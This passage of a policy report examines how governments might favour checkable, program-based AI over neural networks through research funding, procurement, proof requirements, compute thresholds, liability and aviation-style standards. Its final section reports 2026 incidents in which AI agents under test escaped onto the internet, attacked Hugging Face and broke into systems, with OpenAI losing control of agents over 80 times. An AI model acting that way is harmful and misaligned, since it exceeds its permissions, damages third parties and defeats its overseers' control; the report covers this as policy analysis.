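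Some of the arguments against LLMs have also become outdated quickly. In the first CSET study, Zhu listed a lack of mathematical reasoning among the limits of LLMs. By 2026, even critics of scaling accepted that LLMs were solving open problems in mathematics. An alternative that seemed necessary when a government decided to fund it may seem less necessary by the time it produces results.

### Britain's two laboratories

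Britain has tried something closer to CIFAR's approach. In March 2026 the government offered up to £40m over six years for a Fundamental AI Research Lab, plus access to computing worth tens of millions more, according to Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research*. C2D3's *Coordinated call*, a notice to researchers in Cambridge, says the money was for ideas too risky or too early-stage for commercial laboratories.

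By June, UKRI, the national research funder, had chosen two laboratories and raised the plan's total funding to as much as £60m, about the size of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. University College London leads SOFAIR, which will look for new designs that run on widely available hardware. Oxford leads BOLD, whose share is £30m, according to Ntumba in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*.

University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) describes BOLD's plan to replace backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight in a neural network after a mistake. The laboratory also plans to train robots that learn from limited data and AI that works alongside people. Jakob Foerster, who leads the laboratory, says Britain can't win by outspending the largest companies and should look for new ways for AI to learn. None of this is program-based AI,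 and a better learning method might make neural networks harder to displace.

The laboratories avoid Japan's mistake of depending on machines that only they can build, but their funders may be less patient than CIFAR. EPSRC's *Fundamental AI Research Lab* originally offered 80% of a research grant costing up to £7.5m for the first 18 months, plus £1.9m for training. That comes to up to £7.9m, which matches the roughly £8m UKRI has promised each laboratory at the start. The other £44m or so depends on an assessment in autumn 2026, only months after the announcement. Assessors can judge plans and recruitment that early, but they can't expect a scientific result. If they reward whatever looks most certain to succeed, they will push the laboratories back towards work companies already do.

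Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, chaired the panel that judged applications. She would know which ideas the industry was already pursuing, and so which others needed public money. But someone who has succeeded with the dominant approach may underrate its rivals. One appointment doesn't show that this happened, but a funder looking for alternatives would be wise to include reviewers who work on them.

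### Does every new design start with free research?

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for this kind of funding. They want AI to borrow more from neuroscience, and they claim that every major change of architecture in AI began where scientists were free to explore alternatives to the dominant approach. They conclude that supporting academic research is a strategic investment. Their historical claim is worth checking because they are asking for money for their own field.

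The transformer, the design behind most LLMs, is the obvious test. Engineers at Google proposed it in 2017. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time. The transformer instead uses attention, which weights each word by its relevance to every other word. During training it can do this for a whole sentence at once, which suits graphics chips very well. Its inventors therefore had a commercial use in mind and suitable hardware already available, and their design made scaling much more effective.

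Google's engineers turned an idea from academic research into the dominant design, and a public grant may have contributed to that idea. Bengio, who belonged to CIFAR's programme, and two colleagues had earlier added attention to a translation network that read word by word. Google's engineers kept the attention and dropped the word-by-word reading.

Zador and colleagues accept that Bell Labs, IBM and DeepMind have at times given researchers the same freedom, so they can fit this into their claim. But that makes the claim very hard to disprove, because anyone who produces a new design must have been free enough to work on it. It also weakens the argument for funding universities in particular, since a company with enough money and patience would do just as well. Their better argument is that public money can pay for uncertain work when companies would rather improve a profitable product.

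Even so, a funder can't learn from a list of successful changes how often research freedom leads to one. Japan's engineers also had ten years to explore an alternative to the dominant approach, and their work isn't on the list.

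## Can government purchasing create a market for program-based AI?

Japan's logic machines met their speed target but found few customers. A government can be the customer itself. Unlike a grant, which pays researchers whether or not their work succeeds, a purchase order pays for a product that meets a stated requirement, so the supplier bears much of the cost of failure. A large order also guarantees early sales, and suppliers' costs usually fall as they make more, so other buyers may eventually be able to afford the product.

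### How missiles and Apollo made chips cheap

By the 1950s, military electronics had too many parts to be reliable. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) cites a 1952 study that found 60% of the US Navy's electronic equipment was not working properly because of faulty vacuum tubes. Transistors were more reliable, but engineers still had to wire hundreds of them together, and one bad joint could stop the whole system.

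The Army, Navy and Air Force each paid for research into a different approach to making circuits smaller. The Army alone spent $26m on its approach. None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit, which puts many components on a single chip. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first one in 1958 with his company's money, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out how to manufacture it in quantity. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize that led Texas Instruments to pay for the research itself.

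Private customers were doubtful at first. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided not to use the new chips in its main range of computers. Then in 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II missile. Slomovic gives the sales that followed:

| Year | All integrated circuits sold | Sold to the US government | Government share |
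|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4m | $4m | 100% |
| 1963 | $16m | $15m | 94% |
| 1964 | $41m | $35m | 85% |
| 1965 | $79m | $57m | 72% |
| 1966 | $148m | $78m | 53% |
| 1967 | $228m | $98m | 43% |
| 1968 | $312m | $115m | 37% |

The government's share fell even though its purchases kept growing, because lower prices attracted private buyers. Apollo used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, or $4m to $6m in total, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Electronics World's trade survey *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) reports that many of the first chips had cost over $100. By 1965, Fairchild was selling a chip for 99 cents whose circuit would have cost about $6 to assemble from separate parts.

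Mowery reports that production costs fell by 20% to 30% each time the total number of chips ever made doubled. If r is that percentage, then after N doublings

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^N.

A fall from $20 to $1 takes between eight and fourteen doublings. The early ones are easy to pay for, because a company that has made 1,000 chips needs to sell only 1,000 more to reach the next doubling, while one that has made a million needs to sell another million. So a fairly small buyer could make a big difference. The government's purchases in the first three years came to $54m, or roughly half a billion dollars in today's money.

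Langlois (2019), in *Computers and Semiconductors*, says almost all scholars agree that these purchases helped the industry far more than government research funding did. One reason is that the military was willing to buy from any company that could deliver, including new ones. New companies received only 22% of federal semiconductor research contracts in 1959, but they already made 63% of the industry's sales. The military also paid about twice what private customers did, specified the temperatures and failure rates it needed, and often insisted on a second supplier for the same part, which spread the know-how.

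Integrated circuits might well have succeeded later without government purchases. Computer makers also wanted small, reliable parts, and their demand soon mattered more than the military's. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, the first computer to use the chips dates from 1964 and IBM's first from 1969.

As the private market grew, the military lost its influence over the industry. By 1977 the government bought only 12% of American semiconductors. Two years later the Defense Department started a programme to develop very fast chips for its own use, and the cost rose from about $200m to nearly $1bn. Intel refused to take part. The military market was now small, and companies feared that security rules would stop them from selling the results to anyone else.

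### Two requirements that failed

The Defense Department tried to use its purchasing power on software too. In the 1970s, the software in its weapons was written in hundreds of languages and dialects, which made it expensive to maintain. The department held a competition to design a common language, called Ada, that would also catch more mistakes before a program ran. For instance, an Ada programmer can declare metres and feet as different types, and the compiler will report an error if the program tries to add one to the other.

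In 1983 the US Department of Defense required the programming language Ada in new weapons and other critical systems, starting the following year. Congress later wrote a version of the rule into law. But good Ada compilers were slow to arrive, and managers often got exceptions. The commercial software industry also outgrew the military one. It mostly used C and C++, so those languages had more programmers, more tools and cheaper compilers. The requirement didn't cover ready-made commercial software, and from 1994 the department told its managers to prefer commercial products wherever possible.

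In 1997 a National Research Council committee advised keeping the Ada requirement for software written specially for combat systems, where the language had a good record, and dropping it elsewhere. The Defense Department dropped it altogether that April. Ada survived in aircraft and other safety-critical systems, and programmers now use SPARK, a subset of Ada, to write software they can formally verify. But the requirement did not change how most people write software.

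The other failure concerned OSI, a set of rules meant to let computers from any manufacturer exchange data. Governments and standards bodies backed it in the 1980s. The US government published its version, GOSIP, in 1988 and required federal agencies to ask for it in new network purchases from August 1990.

By then TCP/IP, the set of rules behind the internet, already worked. It came free with a popular version of the Unix operating system and had been running on real networks for years, whereas OSI products were late and expensive. Each new computer on the internet gave buyers another reason to choose TCP/IP, which is lock-in of the kind Arthur described. The internet grew from about 300,000 connected machines in late 1990 to more than six million in mid-1995. Agencies could get a waiver if OSI would interfere with their work or cost too much, or comply by buying OSI software and then using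 TCP/IP. The government removed the requirement in 1995.

The federal government had also been working against itself, because DARPA had paid for the development of TCP/IP and another agency was paying for a national network that ran on it. Similarly, the Defense Department now funds research on hybrid AI systems while signing much larger contracts for LLMs.

Governments can sometimes be right to specify a technology and not just performance, as NASA and the Air Force did in 1962. The Minuteman engineers needed a lighter guidance system for their own missile, so they had no reason to ask for a waiver. With Ada and OSI, the manager who had to comply bore the burden, while most of the benefit went to other projects or to whoever maintained the system years later. A requirement to buy program-based AI would have the same weakness if its main benefit were a lower risk to the public.

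### Why proofs did not become a standard requirement

DARPA's HACMS project produced a result that looked as promising as the early chips. The project began by giving professional attackers six weeks with several vehicles and all their source code (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). The attackers took over a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

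The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. They proved, among other things, that it would ignore any command that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The attackers had another six weeks but could not get in. In the next round, the researchers gave them full control of the part of the onboard computer that ran the camera. The attackers destroyed the camera software during a flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. Boeing used the same methods on an uncrewed helicopter, and the attackers couldn't disrupt that either. These tests excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware worked correctly.

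Fisher and colleagues hoped the military would start asking for proofs in its contracts. They hoped companies would develop the skills to win these contracts, then apply them to civilian products such as pacemakers. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Congress directed the Defense Department to study such methods, but this gave suppliers nothing to sell. DARPA says the tools have since reached parts of government and industry.

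One obstacle was a shortage of experts in formal methods. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 worldwide, so most contractors couldn't have met a general requirement. Proofs also took a lot of work. The seL4 operating-system core, which HACMS used, has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Its developers spent more than five times as long proving the code correct as designing and writing it. Verified programs were often somewhat slower as well, because each shortcut that speeds up a program needs more proof.

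The benefit was also hard to see. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference when it flew on the new software. The researchers wanted that, but it means a buyer can't tell what the extra money bought until somebody attacks, whereas anyone could see that an integrated circuit was smaller. Software companies have also seldom had to pay for the damage their bugs cause, so Fisher and colleagues think regulation, liability or insurers would have to make full proofs worthwhile in some industries.

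AI that writes proofs should help with the shortage of experts and the cost, but it doesn't make the benefit any easier to see.

Software suppliers, unlike chip makers, also learn nothing from producing more copies of the same product, because each extra copy costs almost nothing to make. They learn by verifying different programs and building reusable tools. About nine of the twenty person-years spent verifying seL4 went into such tools. To bring costs down as chip makers did, a government would need to order many different verified programs, preferably from several suppliers.

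### Is the state a big enough customer?

Governments are minor customers of the leading AI companies. Even if the Defense Department spent the full value of its OpenAI contract in a single year, that would be 0.4% of the company's reported annualised revenue of about $50bn. To account for the same share of OpenAI's sales as it did of chip sales in 1968, the government would need to spend $18.5bn a year with the company.

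Governments also aren't paying generously for AI the way the military did for early chips. In 2025 Britain invited AI companies to build an assistant to guide people through public services. According to techUK's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), the main contract was for a year-long unpaid pilot, although paid work for other companies would probably follow. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their assistants to US federal agencies for a nominal $1 for the first year. A supplier that gives its product away to enter the government market has little reason to redesign it for the government.

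Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that federal purchasing can still matter a great deal to a leading laboratory. The paper's example is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, over what the military could do with Anthropic's models. The dispute is good evidence that a government can hurt a supplier by threatening to exclude it, but excluding one LLM company mostly helps another.

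Government purchases would make up a much larger share of a market for proofs than of the market for AI in general. In 1962 the US government bought $4m of integrated circuits, while American companies sold $575m of other semiconductors. It dominated the new market by spending less than 1% of the industry's total sales. The market for verified software is probably small enough for a government to do the same. Britain's new AI purchasing scheme has £180m (about $240m), which is nearly half of what the US government spent on integrated circuits in the first three years, after adjusting for inflation. That is enough to matter if the scheme buys the right things.

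### What the British scheme buys

The scheme began with £100m on 31 August 2026. According to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), the scheme helps small companies that can't meet the usual turnover and cash reserve requirements. These companies can receive some of the money upfront and keep the intellectual property they create.

By December the total was £180m, and the government announced the first two contracts. LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* reports that Arondite will receive £3.1m to build software that lets the Ministry of Defence switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword will receive £2m to run leading models on British computers, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of output. The two contracts make up less than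 3% of the money. The next round was due to open on 7 December.

Neither contract rewards checkability. Doubleword's would make neural networks cheaper to use, which gives people another reason to choose them. Arondite's might eventually make it easier to swap an LLM for something else, but the immediate benefit is less dependence on any one LLM company. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* says both winners will do all their development in Britain, and presents the scheme as a way to strengthen security and British business.

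A later contract could do more to promote checkable AI. ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* lists the scheme's four initial problems, one of which is helping organisations understand and control the risks of AI agents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is a partner on that problem. It could reasonably ask for a proof that an agent can't exceed its permissions, but it could also accept a monitoring tool that is itself a neural network.

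The government is described as an early customer under the scheme, but the contracts pay companies to develop and test a product, much as a research contract does. In the 1960s, orders for finished chips had a larger effect than research contracts. To have the same effect here, departments would have to buy the product after a successful trial.

### American rules and proposals

In April 2025 the White House's budget office told federal agencies to favour American AI, avoid becoming dependent on one supplier and keep control of their own data. For uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, it also required testing beforehand, an assessment of the likely effects and monitoring afterwards. A senior official in each agency can waive these safeguards. In July an executive order added that LLMs the government buys should be truthful and politically neutral. A supplier can meet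 all of these requirements with test results, so they give program-based AI no particular advantage.

Arbel proposes tax credits for companies that do safety research, tax credits for customers who choose AI that passes a safety certification, and priority in federal purchasing for companies that lead on safety. He models the research credit on the American tax credit for rare-disease drugs, which he says changed what companies worked on even though they were not short of money.

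| Scheme | Does it reward checkability? | Does it reward local supply? |
|---|---|---|
| British purchasing scheme | Possibly, in the part on AI agents | Yes |
| US purchasing rules of 2025 | No, because tests are enough | Yes, as a preference |
| Arbel's research credit | Only if officials count proofs as safety research | Partly, since companies need an American tax bill to reduce |
| Arbel's customer credit | Partly, because being able to interpret the AI's main reasoning is one of four suggested criteria | No |
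| Arbel's purchasing priority | Only if officials define safety that way | Not necessarily |

The customer credit is the most interesting of these for program-based AI, because foreign companies could also qualify. Arbel compares it with American tax breaks for efficient appliances, which led manufacturers in Korea and elsewhere to redesign their products. But the 10% credit he gives as an example would do little for a technology that is far behind. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 3, the lagging technology sold 1% as much as the leader. A 10% price cut would raise that only to about 1.4%. The credit could easily determine which of two similar LLMs customers buy, so it would mostly reward whichever one passed the certification.

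Arbel admits that nobody yet has complete criteria for certifying AI as safe. He suggests starting with common-sense criteria and updating them once or twice a year. Proofs have an advantage here because a checker either accepts them or doesn't, but someone must still decide what needs proving.

### Promising to buy something that doesn't exist

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if somebody develops it. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5bn in 2009 to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers agreed to sell the vaccine for no more than $3.50 a dose, in return for roughly double that price on about the first fifth of their supply.

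A similar promise could cover verified software for water pumps or medical devices. Suppose a program costs C to write and verify, the attempt succeeds with probability p, and customers will pay R for the result. A company breaks even if the government adds a bonus T such that

p(T + R) = C.

If C is £3m, p is 50% and R is £1m, then T has to be £5m. This is more than the project's £3m cost because the bonus also has to cover the attempts that fail. A grant that let companies just break even would have to be £2.5m per attempt, which also comes to £5m per success. The promised bonus is no cheaper on average, but it leaves the decision to try with companies, which know their own chances better than an official does. It also costs nothing if nobody succeeds.

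But the buyer has to describe the product in advance. Health experts could specify what a vaccine should protect against, and manufacturers already had similar vaccines on sale or close to approval. An engineer can also specify what a pump controller should do. Nobody could write a useful specification for a general program-based AI, so an advance commitment can't do much to produce a replacement for neural networks.

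Companies also have to believe the government will still pay years later. Mowery suggests that military spending on transistor factories in the 1950s may have given firms this confidence. ARIA's programme changed course twice in its first two years. That was sensible for a research agency, but suppliers would hesitate to invest if a promised order could change as easily.

### Who writes the proof?

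Suppose a health service offers £5m for insulin-pump software with a proof that the pump never exceeds a safe dose. A supplier can have an LLM write both the program and the proof, which LLMs already do well in some languages. A company that writes its proofs by hand would probably lose on price. The health service would get an explicit, checked program, but a neural network would have written it, and part of the £5m would go to the network's developer.

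This is a good result for a buyer who only wants a safe pump, but a poor one for someone who wants program-based AI to replace neural networks, because the purchase adds to the demand for LLMs. How much the buyer can do about this depends on what the contract forbids.

If the government requires only a proof about the pump's behaviour, a neural network could control the pump, as long as a checked backup can always take over. A ban on neural networks inside the product would rule that out, and inspectors could enforce it by examining the software. A ban on using neural networks to write the software would be almost impossible to enforce, since finished code doesn't reliably show how it was written. It would also raise honest suppliers' prices, and departments would soon ask for exceptions, as they did with Ada.

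A ban on neural networks inside the product is therefore probably the strictest condition worth trying, and only where an explicit program does the job well. An explicit program may work well for an insulin pump, but it doesn't for recognising objects in a camera image. The HACMS researchers isolated the camera software on their quadcopter instead of trying to verify it, so that its failure couldn't affect the flight.

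The buyer also has to ask for the right proof. A proof that an insulin pump never exceeds the safe dose would also hold for a pump that never releases any insulin. HACMS guarded against this kind of mistake by having the team that tried to break into each vehicle also check that it still did its job. A government could make the same test a condition of payment, but it would need its own experts to write the specification and judge the results, and it would have to compete with its suppliers to hire them from the same small pool of specialists.

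## Can regulation favour program-based AI?

A regulator can set terms for every buyer and seller in a market without paying for the product, whereas a government that buys verified software decides only what its own departments use. But a rule will change the dominant kind of AI only if program-based systems can meet it, neural networks cannot, and regulators enforce it where the main developers sell. If neural networks can also comply, developers will keep using them and file the extra documents. If neither can comply, the rule takes a product off the market with no replacement. And if only a small country enforces the rule, developers can stop selling there.

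### Proof before sale

The proposal in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) comes closest to passing this test. *Provably safe systems* argues that governments should treat AI much as they treat medicines. Developers would have to prove that a potentially harmful system meets safety standards society has agreed on before they deploy it. Enforcement would be automatic, because makers of powerful chips would have to build them to run only code that comes with a valid proof. AI could write the code and the proof but not the checker, which can be very small. One existing checker for general mathematics takes 300 lines of Python.

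Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the systems people deploy under such a rule will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Networks would still do the learning, but other tools would then extract what they had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think a network's advantage lies in how it learns rather than how it runs.

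There is little evidence that the rewriting step would work. MIPS succeeded on only about half of its toy tasks, and nobody has turned an LLM into readable code that does the same job. If the rule took effect now, no general AI system could comply. If rewriting eventually worked, customers would run programs, but developers would still need large networks to discover what those programs should contain. Most of the money and researchers could therefore stay with scaling even under the strictest rule anyone has proposed.

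Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only reliable protection against a very capable attacker. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of its safety exists, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a clever enough AI may find that sequence. This is correct for a mathematical model of the computer, but even when a proof exists, people may be unable to find it. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Nobody could check them one by one, and there may be no shorter proof. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubts that anyone could prove a real general AI safe, partly because a proof based on today's physics might no longer hold if physics were revised.

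A softer rule would require a probability estimate instead of a proof. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it. Nuclear regulators already work this way. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), American regulators require evidence that a reactor design's expected rate of core damage is less than once in 10,000 years.

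Whether neural networks can meet such a rule depends on how strict the number is. If a system fails with probability p on each use, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a developer therefore needs about

n = 3/p

tests in a row without a failure. A limit of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests, which a software company can run in an afternoon. Aviation engineers usually aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing alone would then take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. So a loose limit lets networks in through testing, while a very strict one leaves developers to rely on proof or some other argument about how the system works.

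The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but an attacker's inputs won't resemble the tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends numerical estimates where modelling is possible but warns that for some AI risks their margin of error is unacceptably large. A regulator could not fairly reject a product for missing a limit if nobody can measure whether the product meets it.

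Gatekeeper schemes would make a rule requiring proof easier to meet. The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose applies to the whole system, so a neural network could qualify if a checker verifies its output. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly lists AI-written code, the software around a model and the measures that contain it as suitable for formal verification, but finds that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems themselves behave. A law based on either document would encourage developers to check AI output but leave neural networks dominant.

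### Rules triggered by computing power

Some laws apply to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order of 2023 set its threshold at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would restore that threshold, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

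Training a typical LLM takes about six operations per weight for each token, or short piece of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

operations, which is just under the European threshold. A program that a person writes by hand needs no training at all, so it would escape these duties entirely.

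That exemption is worth too little to make any developer abandon neural networks, because a developer above the threshold has to do more testing and reporting but doesn't have to change its technology. If compliance cost Anthropic $50m a year, it would add about 0.4% to the company's research computing bill, which was running at nearly $12bn a year in early 2026.

The threshold is also a poor measure of capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that "reasoning" models improve by using more computing power when they answer a question, which a count of training operations may miss. He was writing when laboratories reportedly found that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was yielding smaller gains than before. His objection holds even if that was wrong, because a developer close to the threshold can make its model more capable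 in other ways. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Better software around a model can also reveal abilities that its developer never found in testing.

The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds without a new law (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Both powers help regulators keep up with the largest neural networks, but neither gives anyone a reason to build other kinds of AI.

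A hard cap on computing power, which Keep the Future Human also proposes, would constrain developers much more. But it would restrict systems by size, whether or not people can read them. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a system that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over two years and fit under the European figure. Developers would presumably look for more efficient networks before turning to program-based AI. A cap could also apply to a program-based system that a computer found through a very large search.

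### Liability and audits

Liability works through price. If a developer has to pay for the harm its product causes, it will choose a verified program over a neural network when

extra cost of the program < (p_N − p_P) × H,

where p_N and p_P are the two chances of an accident and H is the damages. Suppose an insulin pump controlled by a network kills one patient in 100,000 each year, courts award $5m per death, and a verified program cuts the risk tenfold. The manufacturer saves $45 per patient per year, and should pay up to that much for verification. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows where liability could help. Someone must be able to trace the harm to the product, the damages must be large, and the company must be able to pay them. A disaster that cost more than a developer owned would not influence its choices in full.

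The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is a modest example. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and doesn't require an injured person to prove negligence. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. A company that can show exactly why its program acted as it did will find this presumption easier to rebut, although the rule doesn't mention neural networks. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a company whose systems an AI agent had damaged.

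American state laws for frontier developers have so far relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments before releasing a model. They must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill and removed liability provisions after the industry lobbied them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits every year from 2028.

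Auditors under these laws mainly check whether a company has done what it promised. A developer can promise to test its neural network thoroughly, do so and pass. That may well make the network safer, but it doesn't help a rival technology. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. If that pattern holds, a legislature is unlikely to pass a rule that the industry's main product cannot meet.

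### How aircraft software keeps neural networks out

Aviation has rules of this kind. The American standards body RTCA published the current standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, in 2011. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept compliance with it as evidence that software is fit to fly, and few manufacturers offer other evidence. The standard sets five levels, from software whose failure would have no effect on safety to software whose failure could cause a crash.

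At the top level, engineers have to link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. The links run both ways. Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning when it is close to the ground with its wheels up:

```
if low and wheels_up:
    sound_warning()
```

An inspector should be able to trace the requirement to these lines and the lines back to the requirement. Engineers have to justify or remove any code that serves no requirement. They must also test whether each condition affects the result on its own. Three tests are enough here: one with both conditions true, one with only `low` true and one with only `wheels_up` true.

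Neural networks fit this standard badly. Engineers can trace the code that multiplies inputs by weights, but they can't point to the weights that make the network sound a warning when it should. Some networks also contain no "if", so a single test input runs every line of code. Engineers could then report complete coverage and know almost nothing about what the network would do with a different input.

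Small networks can sometimes avoid the problem. One experimental collision-avoidance system for drones stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which researchers compressed into a set of neural networks a thousandth of the size. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of those networks. Each had only 300 artificial neurons, so the method is far from working on an LLM. But a rule that excludes neural networks today may not exclude all of them later.

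Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is proceeding without such proofs. It published its first plan for AI in 2020 and has since developed an approach it calls learning assurance. A developer first defines the conditions in which the network will work, such as the runways, weather and light that a landing camera will see. It must then show that the training and test data cover those conditions, estimate how well the network will perform on new data, and have the system detect inputs outside its range. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications, starting with systems that assist or work alongside people and that stop learning before they enter service.

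EASA has a good reason to allow neural networks. Manufacturers want cameras that can find a runway, and nobody knows how to write a set of rules describing what a runway looks like in every light. An explicit program can monitor the camera's output, but it can't replace the network. So even a regulator with strong powers and a long-standing preference for traceable code has begun to accept neural networks for useful tasks that programs can't do.

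DO-178C does meet the condition on enforcement, because a manufacturer that can't certify an aircraft in America or Europe has few customers left. That has been enough to keep flight controls running on explicit programs. It has not influenced what most software companies, including LLM developers, build, because they have plenty of customers outside aviation.

### California's zero-emission mandate

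A technology-forcing rule is a legal standard that current products cannot meet, so that industry must develop ones that can. California adopted one for cars in 1990, when its Air Resources Board required a rising share of the cars that the seven largest carmakers offered in the state to have no tailpipe emissions. The rule didn't name a technology, but petrol engines always produce some emissions and few carmakers could afford to leave California, so in practice it required electric cars.

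It then spent nearly two decades retreating.

| Year | What the board or other authorities did |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Required 2% of sales from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003 |
| 1996 | Dropped every requirement before 2003 |
| 1998 | Let very clean petrol cars count for up to six of the ten percentage points |
| 2001 | Let hybrids count for another two points, leaving 2% for cars with no emissions |
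| 2002 | A federal judge blocked the rule after carmakers sued |
| 2003 | Delayed the rule to 2005 and let carmakers comply with a small number of fuel-cell cars |
| 2008 | Cut the number of zero-emission cars due in 2012–14 from 25,000 to 7,500 |
| 2012 | Set requirements that it expected to reach about 15% of sales by 2025 |
| 2022 | Required 35% in 2026 and 100% by 2035, with some plug-in hybrids allowed |
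| 2025 | Congress and the president revoked the federal permission California needed for the 2022 rule, and California sued |

Carmakers produced only a few thousand electric cars under the early version of the rule, and General Motors took back and crushed most of its own. The rule worked much better once another company wanted to make electric cars. A company that sold more zero-emission cars than required could sell its surplus credits to one that sold too few. In the first three months of 2013, Tesla earned $68m by selling credits to the petrol-car companies it was competing with, and made its first profit, $11m. Without the credits, it would have lost money.

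By 2024 about a quarter of new cars sold in California were electric or plug-in hybrids, compared with about a tenth in the whole country. The mandate wasn't the only cause of that difference. Californians also received generous subsidies, and batteries had first improved because people wanted better laptops and phones. Still, the mandate kept some engineers working on electric cars when there was little other demand, and it brought in money for Tesla when the company badly needed it. The mandate took more than twenty years to have a large effect.

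A similar rule for AI would start from a weaker position. When the board acted in 1990, General Motors had just shown a working electric car, though it was expensive and had a short range. General AI has no working program-based equivalent, so a legislature that required one would be asking companies to sell something that doesn't exist. The board could also measure exhaust with an instrument, while an AI regulator would have to decide what counts as proof and which specification must be proved.

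California's retreat also shows how an AI rule might weaken. The board gave petrol cars partial credit for being cleaner than before. An AI regulator under the same pressure might give partial credit for extensive testing in place of a proof, and neural networks would soon meet most of the requirement. Tradable credits look more useful. In a sector where verified programs already work, such as pump controllers, a regulator could require a small verified share of sales and let companies that exceeded it sell credits to those that fell short. Nobody appears to have tried this for software.

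### How governments answered the break-ins

Governments gained an unusually strong reason to act in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. Anthropic and Meta later found that their own systems had also broken into places they shouldn't have. OpenAI has since told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

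The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. In September it persuaded six leading technology companies to sign its Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but isn't binding. In *United States*, Tam describes several bipartisan bills in Congress that would go further, with independent audits, incident reports, evaluation before release and powers to suspend dangerous systems. None had become law by late November.

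The bills differ mainly in who could stop a model and when. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined on 19 November, combines safety frameworks and incident reports with civil penalties and emergency powers. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, complained that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

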